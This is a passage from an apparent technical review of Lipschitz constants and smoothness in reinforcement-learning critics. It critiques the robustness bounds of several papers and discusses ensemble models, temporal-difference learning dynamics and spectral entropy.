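Even a linear function with a gradient norm of 8.069 would often produce such an underestimate. Pairs in random directions would give an average ratio of 1.9, and only about one pair in 300 would exceed 6.047.

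However, the paper does not state the units of the gradient norm. The neighbour estimates use standardised inputs, whereas a gradient with respect to the critic's raw inputs is a slope per original unit. The two figures may therefore not be comparable, and the 25% holds only if they use the same units.

*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) has the same problem because it uses an assumed Lipschitz constant to compute an interval for a policy's return. According to the paper, data alone typically cannot identify an upper bound on the constant of Q^π, and the largest value in a sample tends to be too low. The method therefore multiplies the assumed constant by a factor above 1 and recomputes the interval. This makes the interval wider and safer, but no factor is certain to be large enough.

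### A guarantee from temporal-difference errors

Panda and colleagues also use Lipschitz constants in a theorem about unseen attacks. It bounds the change in return by a constant C times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of temporal-difference errors, one from the new attack and one from the last stage of training. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the critic's target and its output. Over T steps, the main part of the proof gives

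C = L_r(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + L_Q(γ + γ² + … + γ^T),

where L_Q is the slope of the true Q-function. With the estimates for normal conditions, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, C is about 645. This figure is not a valid constant for the theorem, because the estimates may be too low and L_Q refers to a function that nobody measured.

One step of the proof is also wrong. Lemma 3 bounds the distance between two distributions of next states by the distance between the resulting temporal-difference errors. The correct inequality goes the other way. Suppose one attack pushes the drone to the left of an obstacle and another pushes it to the right, and the critic assigns both positions the same value. If the rewards are also equal, the temporal-difference errors are identical, although the next states are far apart.

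A similar guarantee is possible without any slopes. Let e_t be the temporal-difference error at step t, computed from the observations and actions that actually occur. When we add the discounted errors, the critic's values cancel in the same way as in the performance difference lemma, which leaves

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Q̂(s₀, a₀) + e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …

If two runs begin with the same observation and action, their expected returns differ only because of their errors. The difference is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the Wasserstein distance between the two error distributions, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for any critic and any dynamics.

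This argument depends on the sign of each error, but Panda and colleagues' training procedure compares squared errors. Errors of +1 and −1 at every step have the same square, but the returns differ by 200. Measuring the errors under a new attack also requires running that attack, and those runs would give the return directly.

### Upper bounds in model-based learning

An earlier study, *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2022), tracked an upper bound on the slope. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know why agents that learn a model of the environment, and train the critic partly on its predictions, often learn better with several models than with one.

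Zheng and colleagues trained agents on the simulated humanoid with four kinds of model and calculated an upper bound on the value network's Lipschitz constant. A single deterministic model and an ensemble of seven probabilistic models predicted the next state about equally well. But with the ensemble, the upper bound was much lower, the agent performed much better, and the errors the model caused in the critic's targets were much smaller. A flatter value function limits how much an error in a predicted state can change the predicted value. The researchers suggest that the ensemble's varied predictions smooth the value function.

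An upper bound computed from the weights can be many times the true Lipschitz constant, so a decrease in the bound does not prove that the network became flatter. Measuring both the bound and sampled gradient norms on the same critic would be more informative, because the true constant must lie between the largest sampled norm and the bound, as long as both use the same inputs and units.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the slope directly by limiting the norm of every layer in critics for an inverted pendulum. As the limit on the whole network rose from 100 to 1,000, the critic's error in fitting its targets fell sharply, then levelled off. The error due to the learned model kept growing with the limit. Agents performed best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000. These limits are far above the slope of 1 that some gradient penalties aim for, but the networks' actual slopes may have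 been below the limits.

On the humanoid, limiting the layer norms gave a best return of 712 across five settings. A penalty on changes in the critic's value near sampled states, similar to that of Shen and colleagues, reached 5,123. Zheng and colleagues conclude that only the local slope matters, in regions where the model is uncertain. Adding the same methods to soft actor-critic without a learned model improved returns only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the effect of model errors, which differs from resisting an attack on the agent's sensors.

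### Smoothness during training

A slope measured at the end of training may differ from the slopes that the actor followed earlier. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which parts of a value function temporal-difference learning fits first. For a table of values and a fixed policy, they split the error into patterns that the policy's transitions multiply by a factor λ. The error in each pattern shrinks over training time t as

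e^(−t(1 − γλ)).

At γ = 0.99, the error in a pattern that is constant across all states (λ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while the error in a pattern that flips sign at every step (λ = −1) shrinks at a rate of 1.99, or 199 times as fast. Temporal-difference learning therefore fits abrupt differences between successive states long before it fits the overall level of the values. Training directly on observed returns fits all patterns at the same rate.

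"Smooth" here means the value changes little from one step to the next, which is different from having a small slope per unit of distance. Neural networks also tend to fit smooth functions of their inputs first, which works against this effect. In experiments, Lyle and colleagues found that networks trained with temporal-difference learning on tasks with frequent rewards generalised less between states than untrained networks did. This result is consistent with their analysis, but it does not show how the critic's Lipschitz constant changes.

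*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the spectral entropy of critics during TD3 and PPO training. In its usual form, this entropy is high when a matrix stretches many directions by similar amounts and low when it mainly stretches a few. Its relation to the agent's return depended on the task. Spectral entropy cannot replace a slope measurement, because multiplying a weight matrix by 10 makes the layer ten times as steep but leaves the entropy unchanged.
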